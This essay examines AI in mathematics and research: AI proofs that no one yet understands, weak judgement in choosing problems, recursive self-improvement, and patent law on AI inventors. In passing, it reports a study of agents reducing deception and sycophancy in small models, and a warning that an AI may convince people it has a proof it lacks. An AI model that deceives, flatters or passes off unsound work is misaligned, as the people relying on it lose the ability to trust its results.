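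The economist Filipe Campante asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, he argues that experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable as AI proofs accumulate. He may be right, but a result can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Many theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that condition. They don't yet know why the hypothesis is true, and they usually want that explanation more than the answer itself because it helps them with other problems. Bloom similarly says the unit distance result showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than mathematicians suspected, but gave them no powerful new geometric tools.

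The lack of understanding may be temporary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December people had shortened the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 with extreme compression, and that Fields medallists were beginning to follow it. Once they understand it, they will be better able to say whether Claude invented a new kind of mathematics or found a new connection between existing kinds. In September, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that AI still wasn't making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. The proof is the best reason so far to reconsider that judgment.

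### Solving a problem and choosing one

In every case, people chose the problem, sometimes long before. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent AI results have come from running models through lists of other people's questions. Those lists are valuable because of the taste of whoever compiled them. Erdős's problems, for example, were worth solving partly because he had chosen them.

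This doesn't prove that AI can't choose well, because companies have rarely asked it to. They test models on famous problems so that everyone will recognise a success. There are also signs of judgement on a smaller scale. The model that tackled the unit distance problem chose to pursue a disproof rather than a proof, and Claude found a worthwhile related question when it couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. But choosing an approach to a goal is easier than choosing the goal, because the goal helps to show whether the approach is any good.

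AI's inability to propose good conjectures matters more as solutions become easier to produce. A Defector writer argues that good conjectures are a limited resource that mathematicians renew by struggling with old ones, and fears that solving problems on an industrial scale will use them up. If AI could also propose good conjectures, the supply would recover without people. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at building theories, making definitions and asking interesting questions. He was right about the pace of problem-solving, but his forecast isn't evidence that AI can already do those things.

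### AI that does research on AI

Good's argument depends on whether AI can do the research that improves AI. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

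A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His remark and the report can both be right, although he seems to contradict it. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. He may also have been using the term loosely, to mean any AI that helps build its successor.

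The 88% figure doesn't show how much people contributed, because writing the central algorithm and telling an agent to try again both count as steering or contributing. The remaining 12% of changes might be trivial corrections or important inventions. To measure how far we are from recursive self-improvement, we would need to know who came up with the changes that made the models better.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes a more direct test. AI agents worked as alignment researchers, trying to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents therefore produced new knowledge about AI. But people had already identified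 the failures and worked out how to measure them, which is often the hardest part of safety research. The methods also may not work on larger models.

Judging which research is worth doing has proved much harder for AI systems. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25, so the model was probably better than chance, but not by much. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

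With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree, so the labels record informed opinion rather than which proposals would have succeeded. A model with unusual but excellent taste could still do badly. A funder could test this by backing some proposals that models prefer and some that experts prefer, then comparing the results a few years later. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that models have become far better at solving well-defined problems but have not improved similarly at choosing them. Similarly, METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful.

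Weak judgement might slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. If experiments took little enough computing power, agents could try bad ideas along with good ones and keep whatever raised a score. But computing power is scarce, and a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments needs to know which ten of a thousand proposals to try.

### Beyond answers that a computer can check

OpenAI argues that the abilities behind its unit distance proof will also help in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. A model that can hold a long argument together and connect distant fields should be useful in those subjects. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

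A proof checker is hard to replace because it helps to train models and protects people from convincing mistakes. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Mathematicians can guard against this by requiring a proof in Lean, but historians have no equivalent check.

Results in theoretical computer science, such as the one on matrix multiplication, show that success carries over to other fields that rely on proof. It is less clear whether it carries over to physics. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt proves little, and the Navier–Stokes effort used hundreds of times as many tokens. But any theory of quantum gravity would still need an experiment to show that it describes our universe.

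Experiments can also mislead for a long time. In Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, Tao and Patel discuss the astronomer Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre and gave the planets circular orbits. His model made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred one, so an AI trained to maximise accuracy would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's. Kepler first believed a beautiful but mistaken theory that fitted the planets' distances to the five regular solids, and later found the true shape of the orbits. Patel concludes that good ideas survive such periods through a kind of judgement that nobody can describe well enough to train into a model.

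AI systems can also find answers outside mathematics. The automated alignment researchers used experiments rather than proofs, and King's robot scientist Adam made discoveries about yeast in the same way. AI can learn from trial and error wherever results are measurable, tests take little time and money, and a good score really means success. Many problems in engineering and some in biology meet these conditions. Research into ageing is harder, because a trial of whether a drug extends human life could take decades, and quicker measures such as blood tests may not predict the outcome. Work on what a government ought to do is harder still, because people disagree about what would count as success.

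### Inventors and authors in law

Courts have dealt with AI inventors mainly in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023. Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, listing another of his AI systems as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

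People can still patent inventions they make with AI. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its more detailed 2024 guidance with guidance that treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. The person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Copyright also protects what a person contributes to a work, such as an original selection or arrangement of AI-generated images. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing prompts alone is generally not enough for copyright protection.

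These rules don't settle whether an AI can have a decisive idea. The court in *Thaler v. Vidal* interpreted the word "individual" in a statute and declined to discuss the nature of invention. If an engineer asked only for an engine that used less fuel and a model designed a new one, the law would not recognise the model as the inventor, and the engineer might not qualify either. A new and useful design could therefore have no legal inventor. A company in that position would have a reason to exaggerate its engineer's contribution, so patent records may become a poor guide to how much AI invents.
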